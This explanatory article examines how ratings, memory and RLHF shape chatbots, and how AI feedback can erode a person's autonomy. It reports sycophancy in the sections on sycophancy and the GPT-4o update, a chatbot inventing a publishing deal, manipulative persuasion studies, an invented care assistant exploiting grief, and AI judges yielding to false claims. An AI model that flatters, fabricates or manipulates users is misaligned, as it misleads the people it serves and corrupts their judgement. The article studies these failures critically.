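# Feedback Fidelity and Personal Sovereignty in Human-AI Feedback Loops

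## What are feedback fidelity and sovereignty, and which feedback loops do they concern?

People and AI systems assess each other, and because each assessment can change the side that receives it, together they form a feedback loop. Feedback to the AI is any signal from a person that a system uses to adjust itself, either at once or when its developers next train it. For example, a person might rate a chatbot's answer, pick the better of two answers or correct a mistake. Feedback from the AI is a system's assessment of a person's work, beliefs, plans or conduct, including praise and advice. For example, a chatbot might comment on an essay, a business plan or someone's behaviour towards a friend.

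A woman argues with her brother over who should drive their father to his hospital appointments. That evening she describes the argument to a chatbot, which replies that she was right and that her brother was being selfish. She feels better and presses the thumbs-up button under the reply. The company behind the chatbot uses her rating, along with many others, to train its next model, which other people will ask about their own quarrels.

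Feedback went in both directions here, and it may be inaccurate in both. The chatbot had only one side of the story. The woman's thumbs-up might mean that she found the verdict fair, that the reply cheered her up, or just that it came quickly, and the button does not record which. She also never decided that her relief that evening should shape what a model tells strangers.

Feedback fidelity is how closely a signal matches what its receiver takes it to indicate. Feedback to the AI has high fidelity when it matches the person's considered judgement, and feedback from the AI has high fidelity when it matches the real merits of the case. Sovereignty is the person's standing as final authority over their own judgements and values, and over how others read and use their signals. The idea draws on philosophical theories of autonomy (self-government). Fidelity and sovereignty can each be present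 without the other. A webcam that secretly tracked the woman's eyes might give a fairly accurate record of what she liked, but it would undermine her sovereignty. Someone with full control over her data can still give low-fidelity feedback by pressing a button carelessly.

"Feedback fidelity and personal sovereignty" is not an established term, and the definitions here are working definitions. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) uses "fidelity" only for how accurately the machine's output to the human describes the model's behaviour. It notes that simplifying this output so that people can follow it limits its fidelity. *Interpretive Authority* uses "affective sovereignty" in a framework meant to align emotional AI with human dignity and autonomy. The definitions here are broader than either of these uses.

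### Three loops at three speeds

The fastest loop runs inside a single conversation. Suppose the woman adds that her brother did offer to pay for a taxi. Her message becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next reply, and may change that reply. The model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same. Such feedback is common. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled the user's turns in 109 conversations from two public collections and found feedback in more than half of what users wrote later in a conversation. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

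A slower loop carries information from one conversation to the next. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) defines personalisation as an AI system adapting its behaviour to information it has, or can infer, about an individual user. In the paper's experiment at Google DeepMind, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days discussing relationships with a chatbot. For one group, the researchers summarised each participant's earlier sessions every night and put the summary into the next day's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. A second group's chatbot received a summary of a survey the participant had filled in beforehand, and a control group's chatbot received neither summary. The personalised groups differed from the control group in how they sought advice and shared information. However, participants' sense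 of closeness to the chatbot, and of its competence, changed mainly with repeated use and less with personalisation. So even a chatbot with no memory can affect a returning user, because the user remembers earlier conversations.

Commercial products now build such memories on their own. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as a request to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn memories from past chats unprompted. The version OpenAI launched in 2026 lets users read and correct a summary of these memories. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. If a line such as "brother is unreliable" ends up in the woman's memory summary, the assistant may start from it when she asks about Christmas plans months later.

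The slowest loop is the training of new models, where one person's feedback can affect everyone else's chatbot. GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, had five major updates in its first year. For the 25 April 2025 update, developers added a reward signal (a score that steers training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become too eager to please. It suspected that the new signal had contributed, along with other changes.

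A rating can also send more data into this loop than the user expects. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may still train on an entire conversation if the user rates a reply in it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy. When a user gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, and it may use the feedback for training after separating it from the user's ID. The woman who meant only to approve one reply may therefore have handed over her full account of the quarrel, including her brother's part in it.

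### The signals and their usual readings

Developers work with several kinds of signal, and each comes with a customary interpretation.

| Signal | In the quarrel | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The woman sees two replies and picks one | The one she picked is better |
| Thumbs or other reaction | She presses thumbs up | The reply was good |
| Correction | She points out that her brother offered to pay for a taxi | The reply was wrong or incomplete on this point |
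| Implicit behaviour | She reads to the end, keeps chatting, comes back the next day | The replies satisfied her |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models most of these signals as choices from a set of options. The options are the two replies for a comparison, the points on the scale for a rating, and the changes the person could have made for a correction. If people tend to choose what they think best, software can learn from all of these signals in the same way, but people violate that assumption in ordinary ways.

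Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are the most familiar feedback signal, but their meaning is vague. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback, most often through thumbs. They then tested a prototype with 13 eBay users. Some thought they were rating the text in front of them, while others thought they were rating the feature as a whole. When they imagined a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some participants skipped the thumbs and looked for another way to report it. The sample is too small to show how common these responses are, but it does show that people can press the same button to rate different things.

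The users who press the thumbs buttons are also unusual. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give ratings of this kind. Metz and colleagues suggest that an optional thumb tends to mark a very good or very bad reply, so it should not count the same as an answer to a direct question. The absence of a rating also has to be interpreted. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the heart emoji that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a reply. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Their training data labeled a reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, so a reply that somebody found useful but left unmarked got the same label as a bad one.

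Typed praise can also mislead developers. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that came before praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. When they inspected these cases, they found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. A developer who treats "great job" as a sign of a good answer would, in those cases, reward the model for giving in.

Behaviour is the most plentiful feedback signal, but the least closely tied to what a person wants. Google PAIR's design guide *Feedback + Control* warns that someone may open an item to dismiss it or out of passing curiosity, so a click does not establish that the person wants more of the same. Behavioural data can still help predict preferences. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 crowd workers who had agreed to it. Using only the text of two replies,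 a program predicted which one a worker preferred about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With the mouse and gaze data, accuracy rose to 64%. This gain in fidelity came from signals that most people do not know they give off. Google PAIR advises developers to get permission before collecting implicit feedback and to let users opt out.

### From ratings to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a standard way to turn such signals into changes in a model. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps, which developers often repeat:

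1. Developers take a model that can already produce text, have it generate answers, and ask people to judge them.
2. They train another model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
3. They let the original model generate new answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the original so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually discourages it from drifting too far from where it started.

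Nobody needs to read the answers in the third step, because the reward model stands in for the raters.

When the judgements are comparisons, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take as their main example. If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

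P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If answer A tells the woman she was right and scores 2, and answer B asks what her brother had said and scores 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the model predicts that 1/1.37, or about 73%, of raters will prefer A. With equal scores, it would predict an even split. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%.

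Training works in the other direction, from choices to scores. If 73 of 100 raters picked A and 27 picked B, the scores that fit best are about one point apart. The gap would be wider without the 27 votes for B. But the raters' reasons are lost. Some of the 73 may have picked A because they thought it was correct, and others because they found it kinder, but the reward model receives the same number for both.

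A thumb or heart rates a single reply rather than comparing two, so developers handle this feedback a little differently. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart, based on the reply and up to ten preceding turns of conversation. They then trained a chatbot on this score and on scores for helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. In such a system, the woman's thumb has a tiny effect on one of several scores used to train the next model, and the developers decide how much that score counts.

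The reward model learns what people approve of, and Casper and colleagues stress that this can differ from what is good. Even if the reward model imitated the raters perfectly, training could still push a model toward outputs that people approve of but that aren't good.

### Sycophancy

One form of that difference is sycophancy, which is agreement, validation or flattery beyond what the facts or the merits of the case support. It can mean agreeing with a false claim or endorsing someone's conduct, and the two need different tests. Suppose the woman writes that the hospital has no transport service for patients, and the chatbot agrees although the hospital has one. Anyone can look up the answer. If the chatbot tells her she was right to shout at her brother, judging that response depends on values as well as on facts that only the family knows.

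In their formal analysis, Shapira and colleagues measure a model's sycophancy as its average rate of agreement on prompts in which the user states or implies something untrue. They note that other researchers also include uncritical moral endorsement and excessive praise. The narrower definition is easier to test, but it would miss most of what could go wrong in the quarrel.

A wider definition of sycophancy has to allow for deserved agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. Its automated grader first assigns the user's claim to a category, such as valid, invalid, contested, value-based or unverifiable, and then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreeing with a valid claim does not count as sycophancy, and strongly challenging one counts as a separate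 error. The grader matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 examples, although the labellers were three of the study's authors, who had discussed their disagreements.

The results differ between claims about facts and claims about conduct. For each set of human preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues computed how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. When the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, this margin was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between models, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. Evidently, not all raters reward flattery about conduct, and whether they do may depend largely on who they are and what the collectors ask of them.

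Memory can also increase sycophancy. When the same researchers placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports no increase from memory profiles in Meta's Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building them. Only an assistant with a memory can show another kind of sycophancy, which is affirming memories it does not hold. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this. If the woman writes "as I told you, he did the same last year" and the chatbot agrees without any such record, it has invented evidence against her brother.

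Whether the original reply was sycophantic depends on what happened between the two of them. If the brother had dodged every appointment for a year, "you were right" may have been fair, but the chatbot got there by luck. Her account alone justified some sympathy and a question about his side.

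## What must hold for a person to remain sovereign in such a loop?

A more accurate chatbot would have asked the woman what her brother had said. But accuracy alone would not ensure that she decided how to handle the quarrel, because a company that understands a person well can also use that understanding to steer her. Four invented cases show how either fidelity or sovereignty can exist without the other.

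A care company's assistant has learned from the woman's messages that she agrees to almost anything once someone mentions her late mother. Whenever she hesitates over a paid transport plan for her father, the assistant brings up her mother, and she eventually signs. The company used the assistant's accurate reading of her feedback against her.

A cookery app wrongly infers that a man loves coriander because he once tapped the wrong recipe. The app shows him this inference and lets him delete it, but he doesn't bother and goes on cooking what he likes.

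The other two cases concern feedback from the AI. A hospital's software is very accurate at estimating each patient's risk of becoming addicted to painkillers. Any doctor who departs from its estimates faces an investigation, so one doctor always follows them, even when she disagrees. In the other case, a novelist asks a chatbot about a draft, and it wrongly advises her to cut the chapter that holds the plot together. She compares this advice with notes from two friends and keeps the chapter.

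Better signals would help the man and the novelist, who are already sovereign. Better signals would not help the doctor, and they would make the care company's assistant more effective.

### Competence and authenticity

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines what happens to people, such as doctors, judges and drivers, who use AI outputs to make decisions. It defines autonomy as the ability to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own, and divides it into competence and authenticity. Competence covers the capacities a person needs to decide well, such as memory, planning and self-control. Authenticity requires that the person's motives and values are their own, and that no illegitimate outside influence has distorted them. Either can fail in one area of life and not in others, so a radiologist may get worse at reading scans but run the rest of her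 life as before.

Competence can fail in the moment because AI errors rarely come with a warning. During an MRI scan, a radiologist can see that a patient isn't holding their breath and pause the machine. But a chatbot's wrong answer can look just like a right one, so the user doesn't know when to check it. Competence can also suffer over time. In one experiment that Buijsman and colleagues cite, students reviewed each other's work with an AI tool. When the researchers took the tool away, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. The study did not follow them for long, so they may never have acquired the skill, rather than having lost it.

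Authenticity is harder to judge, since people's values also change for good reasons. Buijsman and colleagues propose a minimal requirement that the person be able, in principle, to become aware of the change, since otherwise they cannot ask whether it fits who they are. They discuss an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote about social media with an assistant biased for or against it. Participants' posts and later opinions leaned towards the assistant's side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view. Influence can therefore easily go unnoticed, but the experiment doesn't show that participants were unable to become aware of it, because someone who learned of the bias later could still reconsider.

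In the quarrel, the woman lacks competence if she cannot tell that the chatbot's verdict is based on only half the story. Her authenticity is at risk if months of such verdicts lead her, without her realising it, to care more about being right than about getting on with her brother. Buijsman and colleagues consider the change in values more serious. People may regain competence once the system is gone, but they may not want their old values back.

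### Authorship of one's own reasoning

Konigsberg, in *Cognitive Sovereignty*, is concerned with how people reach their conclusions. Konigsberg defines cognitive sovereignty as the capacity to maintain genuine authorship over the process by which one arrives at beliefs, judgements and conclusions. It has three parts:

- Displacement detection is the ability to notice when a system is doing one's reasoning, rather than supplying material to reason with.
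- Process connection is active engagement with how one's judgements form, including the evidence and the uncertainty behind them.
- Authorship discrimination is the ability to tell a conclusion one has worked out from one that one has absorbed and then approved.

Konigsberg gives the example of a policy analyst who has an AI system draft a position paper. She checks the arguments, finds them sound and approves them. Her critical thinking is fine, but she might not be able to construct the same arguments herself.

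The evidence for a separate capacity is thin. Konigsberg draws on experiments by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which people used ChatGPT to solve reasoning problems from a law school admission test. They scored three points above a norm population but overestimated their scores by four points on average. Konigsberg reads this as a failure of authorship discrimination, but the participants may have known which answers came from ChatGPT and trusted them too much. Konigsberg acknowledges that nobody has yet built an instrument to measure cognitive sovereignty.

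A philosophical objection draws on Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if it does the job of memory. If a chatbot can be part of the mind in the same way, then the analyst's arguments are hers after all. Konigsberg replies that a notebook stores what its owner already believes, while a chatbot produces arguments its user never had. Konigsberg also points out that even if Clark and Chalmers are right, one can still ask whether the analyst could think without the chatbot.

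*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same idea. If people think with a system, a company that restricts it is interfering with their thinking, and owes them a justification and some way to consent to the restriction or contest it. The point has force even for readers who doubt that a chatbot can be part of a mind, because a person who has organised her work around an assistant loses something when the company changes it overnight without asking her.

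Another objection is that the field already has enough terms. Philosophers use "intellectual autonomy" or "epistemic autonomy" for the disposition to think for oneself, and "epistemic agency" for taking an active and responsible part in forming one's beliefs. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) uses "epistemic sovereignty", and *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "epistemia" for a condition in which people seem to have an answer without having done the work of judging. One of these terms would often be enough to describe the effects of feedback from the AI. For example, if a chatbot flatters the woman into a false belief, "a loss of epistemic autonomy" describes it well.

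But these terms are about what and how a person thinks. They don't cover what happens to her thumbs-up, which a company can use to train a model even when her own thinking is sound. Privacy law is more useful there, but it doesn't address whether the chatbot's verdict was fair. A single term for both problems is useful because each can make the other worse. For example, a stored line such as "brother is unreliable" can skew later advice. Where a system neither stores nor learns from what people tell it, the older terms are enough.

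### Good reasons also change minds

A chatbot can change the woman's mind without reducing her sovereignty. It might have pointed out that her brother works nights, which is a good reason to think again. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) calls this rational persuasion, meaning influence that offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, is open about its goals, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It counts manipulation as a harm even when the person ends up no worse off, and assesses any bad outcome separately.

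A change of belief therefore cannot be used to measure manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues cite Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that AI persuasion depended mainly on how rich in facts the replies were, and much less on personalisation. In their own nine studies, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro argue for one side of a question while pursuing a hidden goal. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success in changing beliefs or behaviour, so an auditor would have to examine both the tactics and their effects.

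A selection of facts can also mislead. A chatbot could list three times the brother was late and leave out the winter when he did all the driving. Each item would be true and relevant, and the woman could check them all without finding the omission.

It is hard to say what makes influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. A popular version of the first holds that manipulation is hidden, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) likewise stresses influence that people do not fully recognise. But nagging and guilt trips are commonly counted as manipulation even though they are hard to miss.

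In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) argues that influence is manipulative, whether or not it is hidden, if it aims to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons to the person does not explain why the influencer chose this means. Klenk calls this indifference. The test suits AI because we can apply it to what an influence is for without assuming that the system intends anything. By this test, a recommender system that shows people whatever holds their attention is manipulative. A chatbot trained on users' ratings would be too, to the extent that training favoured praise because praise earned thumbs-ups, even if nobody at the company wanted to mislead anyone.

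The test may count too much as manipulation. A friend who says something kind after a bad day is trying to cheer the person up, not to reveal reasons, and few people would call that manipulative. The test is more convincing for verdicts and advice, because people take these as reasons. The woman can accept sympathy without treating it as a judgement on the case, but she would take "You were right" as one. That judgement is worthless if the chatbot produces it because it pleases her.

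### Choices that the system has already shaped

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that a person can have plenty of options and feel no pressure, yet still not be choosing in a full sense. Ji builds on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of big decisions. A person opts when they make a life-changing choice that may be impossible to undo, aware of the life they are giving up. They convert when something overtakes their agency and forces a new outlook on them, and drift when small steps commit them to a future before they realise it. Ji argues that AI can push people into converting or drifting while they still appear to be opting. For example, a system ranks some careers, the person picks the top one, and the decision seems to have been theirs all along.

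One of Ji's two examples is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and named a place in his town where he would meet an agent. He prepared carefully, but no meeting took place. He printed more than 500 pages of chat records and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. The other example is a student who chooses computer science because AI has made it look like a good career, just as AI is making entry-level programming jobs scarcer.

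Neither example isolates the harm Ji has in mind. Flattery and fabrication explain most of what happened to the guard, and the student's trouble comes largely from a changing job market. Still, Ji identifies a real limit of consent. If a system has already determined which futures look realistic to a person, their final approval is weak evidence of who made the choice.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* goes further and argues that even a system that does exactly what people intend is dangerous, because it can also change what they intend. Once it has, satisfying the new intention counts as success. In an illustrative simulation, a person repeatedly chooses among four actions whose values drift at random but which are equally rewarding in the long run. An AI with a perfect model of the person's values works out the best action and nudges its value, with 1/200 of the force of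 the random drift. Within 10,000 steps, the person has practically only one choice left and earns much more reward than without the AI.

A simplified calculation shows how such a weak nudge can matter. Suppose a typical random change has size 1 and each nudge has size 1/200. Random changes partly cancel out, so after 10,000 independent steps they have typically moved a value by about √10,000, or 100. If the nudges all go the same way, they have moved it by 10,000/200, or 50. With enough steps, the nudges would move the value further than the random changes do.

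The researchers built the nudge into the simulation, so the result shows what a small, steady influence could do, not that real assistants exert one. Whether the simulated person has lost anything is also debatable, given the higher reward. A commenter on the post objected that people value having good options, so an AI that had learned their values would preserve those options. The author replied that human values are flexible, and that optimisation could weaken the wish for options like any other. They disagree about how robust that wish is. *Position* (2024), a version published at a machine learning conference, is more cautious. It argues that aligning truthful AI with human intent alone is "insufficient", and that people's long-term agency may need separate protection.

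The remedy in the original post is hard to reconcile with sovereignty. It would remove as much live human feedback as possible from safety evaluations and leave AI systems to judge how their actions affect people. The woman might keep more of her options, but she would no longer have the final say on which ones matter.

Nobody forms their values alone, and Ji accepts that teachers, families, markets and stories always shape what people hope for. But unavoidable influence does not excuse deliberate steering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this situation to a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other but still may not shove a rival out of the door. Ji worries specifically that AI compresses many slow and competing influences into a single quick path. The woman's aunt and her colleague might disagree about her brother, and she would have to think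 about who was right.

Other people can also be the controlling influence. If a person's family makes all their decisions, a chatbot may be their only outside source of advice. A person can depend on others, including machines, and remain sovereign. Sovereignty is at risk when all of a person's advice comes from one source, or from sources that share an interest in the answer.

### Five candidate conditions

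These accounts suggest that a person in a feedback loop should be able to notice its influence, contest the system's reading of them, revise or withdraw a signal, get independent evidence, and decide without the system.

A person must first notice an influence, because nobody can contest one they don't know about, but noticing isn't enough. Klenk mentions house buyers who know why the estate agent has been baking cookies, and customers who can see that a company has made its subscription tiresome to cancel. Klenk also warns that defining manipulation as hidden puts the burden on victims to spot it. That would be especially unfair here because, as Konigsberg points out, the people whose judgement has eroded most may be the least able to tell. Requiring the operator to make the influence easy to discover is more reasonable than requiring users to be constantly on guard.

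The ability to contest a reading matters most when other people act on it. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted. It screens the patient's whole purchase history, which can include painkillers bought for a pet, but does not take the patient's explanation into account. The patient needs someone who will listen and can set the prediction aside. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) argues that a formal right to approve or reject an output is not enough, and that people should also be able to compare it with evidence, revise it, ask for other interpretations or suspend judgement. Ji adds that the usual procedures tell people how to get a better result but do not address whether the system is pursuing the right goal. The woman may want to correct "brother is unreliable", but she may also want to tell the assistant not to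 keep opinions about her family.

Being able to revise or withdraw a signal protects people who have changed their minds, or who only formed a preference because someone asked for one. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) notes that a system can complete a task and still fail to preserve the user's agency, for example by making consequential decisions difficult to reverse. But some signals cannot be fully taken back. The woman can ask a company to delete her thumbs-up, but a model already trained on it keeps whatever it learned, and strangers may already have read its replies. A workable condition would be that she can stop further uses and is told, before she presses the button, when it will be too late to undo the rest.

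Independent evidence lets a person check the AI's feedback. *Position* (2026) contrasts search engines, which show competing sources side by side, with chatbots, which merge them into one fluent answer and leave the user with less to compare. If the woman pastes her account into a second chatbot, it will have only the same half of the story, so a phone call to her brother would tell her more. She doesn't need to check everything the chatbot says, but unless she can check some of it, she can't know when to trust it.

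The last condition, deciding without the system, needs both permission and ability. The doctor in the invented case has real counterparts. According to Buijsman and colleagues, doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises get labelled as overprescribers and risk losing their licence, so they are only formally free to disagree with it. The students who reviewed each other's work were free to carry on without the AI tool, but they were less able to review well without it.

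A person can remain sovereign without keeping the ability to do everything alone. Buijsman and colleagues see nothing wrong with a programmer getting worse at writing code unaided, as long as the programmer and the AI together do better than the programmer did before. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for how well AI assistants support human agency, acknowledges that some users may prefer assistants that score lower on it. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* treats dependence on AI and mental effort as separate dimensions, so a person can rely heavily on a system and still think hard about what it produces.

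Konigsberg allows that adopting an AI system's reasoning can be rational if the person is competent to evaluate it, understands the system's limits and makes a deliberate decision. Requiring competence is too strict a test of sovereignty. Patients defer to surgeons whose reasoning they can't check, and they remain in charge as long as they chose to defer, know what they have agreed to, and can stop or get a second opinion. The same should apply to AI. But some decisions lose their point when someone else makes them. The programmer can leave the code to an AI, but if the woman lets a chatbot decide whether she forgives her brother, it is doubtful that she has forgiven him.

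Meeting all five conditions does not guarantee sovereignty. The care company could explain its methods in the settings, let the woman edit her profile and delete her messages, link to rival services and allow her to cancel at any time. It could still keep mentioning her mother whenever she hesitated, because the conditions describe what she can do without limiting how the company may influence her. A further rule is needed, along the lines of Klenk's test, that the operator must not choose whatever influence works without regard to whether it gives her reasons.

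That rule is difficult to enforce because the wording of a message often does not show whether it is manipulative. Klenk observes that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. To tell which, one has to know why the speaker chose those words, which for a chatbot means finding out what its training rewarded.

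## Does a person's feedback say what the person thinks?

Developers train chatbots to give the replies that raters seem to prefer. They usually assume that a rater already prefers one reply and that the rating reports this preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often have no such preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several issues the answers were close to random, which suggests that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

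In other cases people do form a preference, but only when asked, and how they are asked affects the result. This is called preference construction. For example, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

Ratings can still be worth collecting. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than the other. They also accept that someone who picks reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from. They expect more trouble with questions of value, such as whether a reply is harmful or emotionally supportive. The woman's thumbs-up for a verdict on her brother is a rating of this kind.

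### Choice blindness

In a choice blindness experiment, researchers secretly replace the option a person chose with the one they rejected and see whether the person notices. Johansson and colleagues (2005) did this with pictures of faces, and participants missed 87% of the swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applies the same method to the kind of comparison developers use for RLHF.

Fifty people on Prolific, a website for paid online studies, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of their choices, participants saw a new page with only the reply they had chosen and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per participant, the page showed the rejected reply instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. Thirty-nine of the 50 missed all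 four of their swaps.

One pair of replies explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose the reply that mentioned the planet Venus, then saw the other one, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". In 42 cases (21%), the justification drew on the swapped-in reply in this way. In 69 cases (about 35%), it fitted the reply the participant had chosen, even though the other one was on screen. Another 71 justifications were too vague to trace to either reply.

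The 91% describes what happened after participants had made their choice, so an ordinary RLHF project would have recorded the right label. The missed swaps show that people do not reliably check whether a choice attributed to them is theirs, but they may still have had good reasons for the original choice. The 69 justifications that fitted the original reply suggest that they often did. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing, since a paid worker gains little by reporting what looks like a glitch. Nine people described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not objected to any of them at the time.

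A sample of 50 is small, but the rate is so high that a larger sample probably wouldn't change the broad result. A bigger limitation is that the replies were short, the participants had never seen them before, and nothing depended on the choice. People do better when they care about the subject. In an experiment by Hall and colleagues (2012), which Wu cites, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their answers on moral questions. Professional annotators might also do better than Prolific workers, and many annotation tools keep both replies on the screen.

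Choice blindness also matters for sovereignty, because a false report of someone's choice can change what they choose next. Wu cites experiments in which people who were misled about which face they had preferred carried the false preference into later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. Similarly, if an assistant with a faulty memory tells the woman that she prefers blunt advice, she may accept this and start asking for it.

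### Asking the same person again

Asking people to make the same choice twice tests more directly whether the choice is stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with pairs of replies to people's own past ChatGPT questions. Half of the replies drew on stored information about the person. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

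These people were judging answers to their own questions, so unfamiliar material cannot explain the changes. But there were only ten of them, and some may have changed their minds for good reasons. The scale also included "about the same", so someone who moved from a slight preference to a tie counted as inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues analysed two public datasets and found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent annotators had only added random noise, the verdicts should have changed less, so their answers probably leaned in a particular direction.

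The remaining annotators were not necessarily right. People who answer inconsistently may find the questions harder or have different values from the rest, and a developer who drops them also excludes their views. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers that reflect no preference, interpreting constructed preferences with caution, and rewriting questions that people understand in different ways. Consistency checks cannot detect these differences in understanding, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive will both appear reliable.

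### AI models as judges

Developers can also replace human raters with AI models. Wu tested fifteen of these, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs of replies. Each model picked a reply and gave its reasons, and Wu then praised it as if it had picked the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

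The task was easier than the human version because the model's earlier answer was still in the text it was processing. In a further test, the models stated their choice without giving reasons. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false claim significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six still caught nearly every case. Wu concludes that some models only match the claim against their own earlier words, while others go back to the two replies.

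Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but said the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider, the typical model switched in 91% of cases. This figure covers thirteen of the fifteen models, because a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. The result is more worrying for chatbots talking with users than for AI judges labeling training data, because usually nobody argues with the judges. All fifteen models are older than today's leading ones, which may behave differently.

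### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To see how much unreliable labels matter, Wu reversed some of the labels on 160,800 pairs of replies and then trained two reward models on the pairs. DeBERTa had 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B had about 2 billion. Wu tracked how often each model gave the preferred reply the higher score (its accuracy), and by how much on average (its margin).

DeBERTa's margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and Gemma's halved at about 33%. Accuracy barely moved: DeBERTa's fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

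The Bradley-Terry model shows why one measure can change while the other doesn't. Suppose again that 73 of 100 raters prefer reply A, which puts it about one point ahead of reply B. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, A keeps about 58 of its votes and gains about 5 of B's, for a total of 64. The best-fitting gap shrinks to about 0.6 points, but A is still ahead, so accuracy on this pair is unchanged. If half of the labels are reversed, the expected result is a tie.

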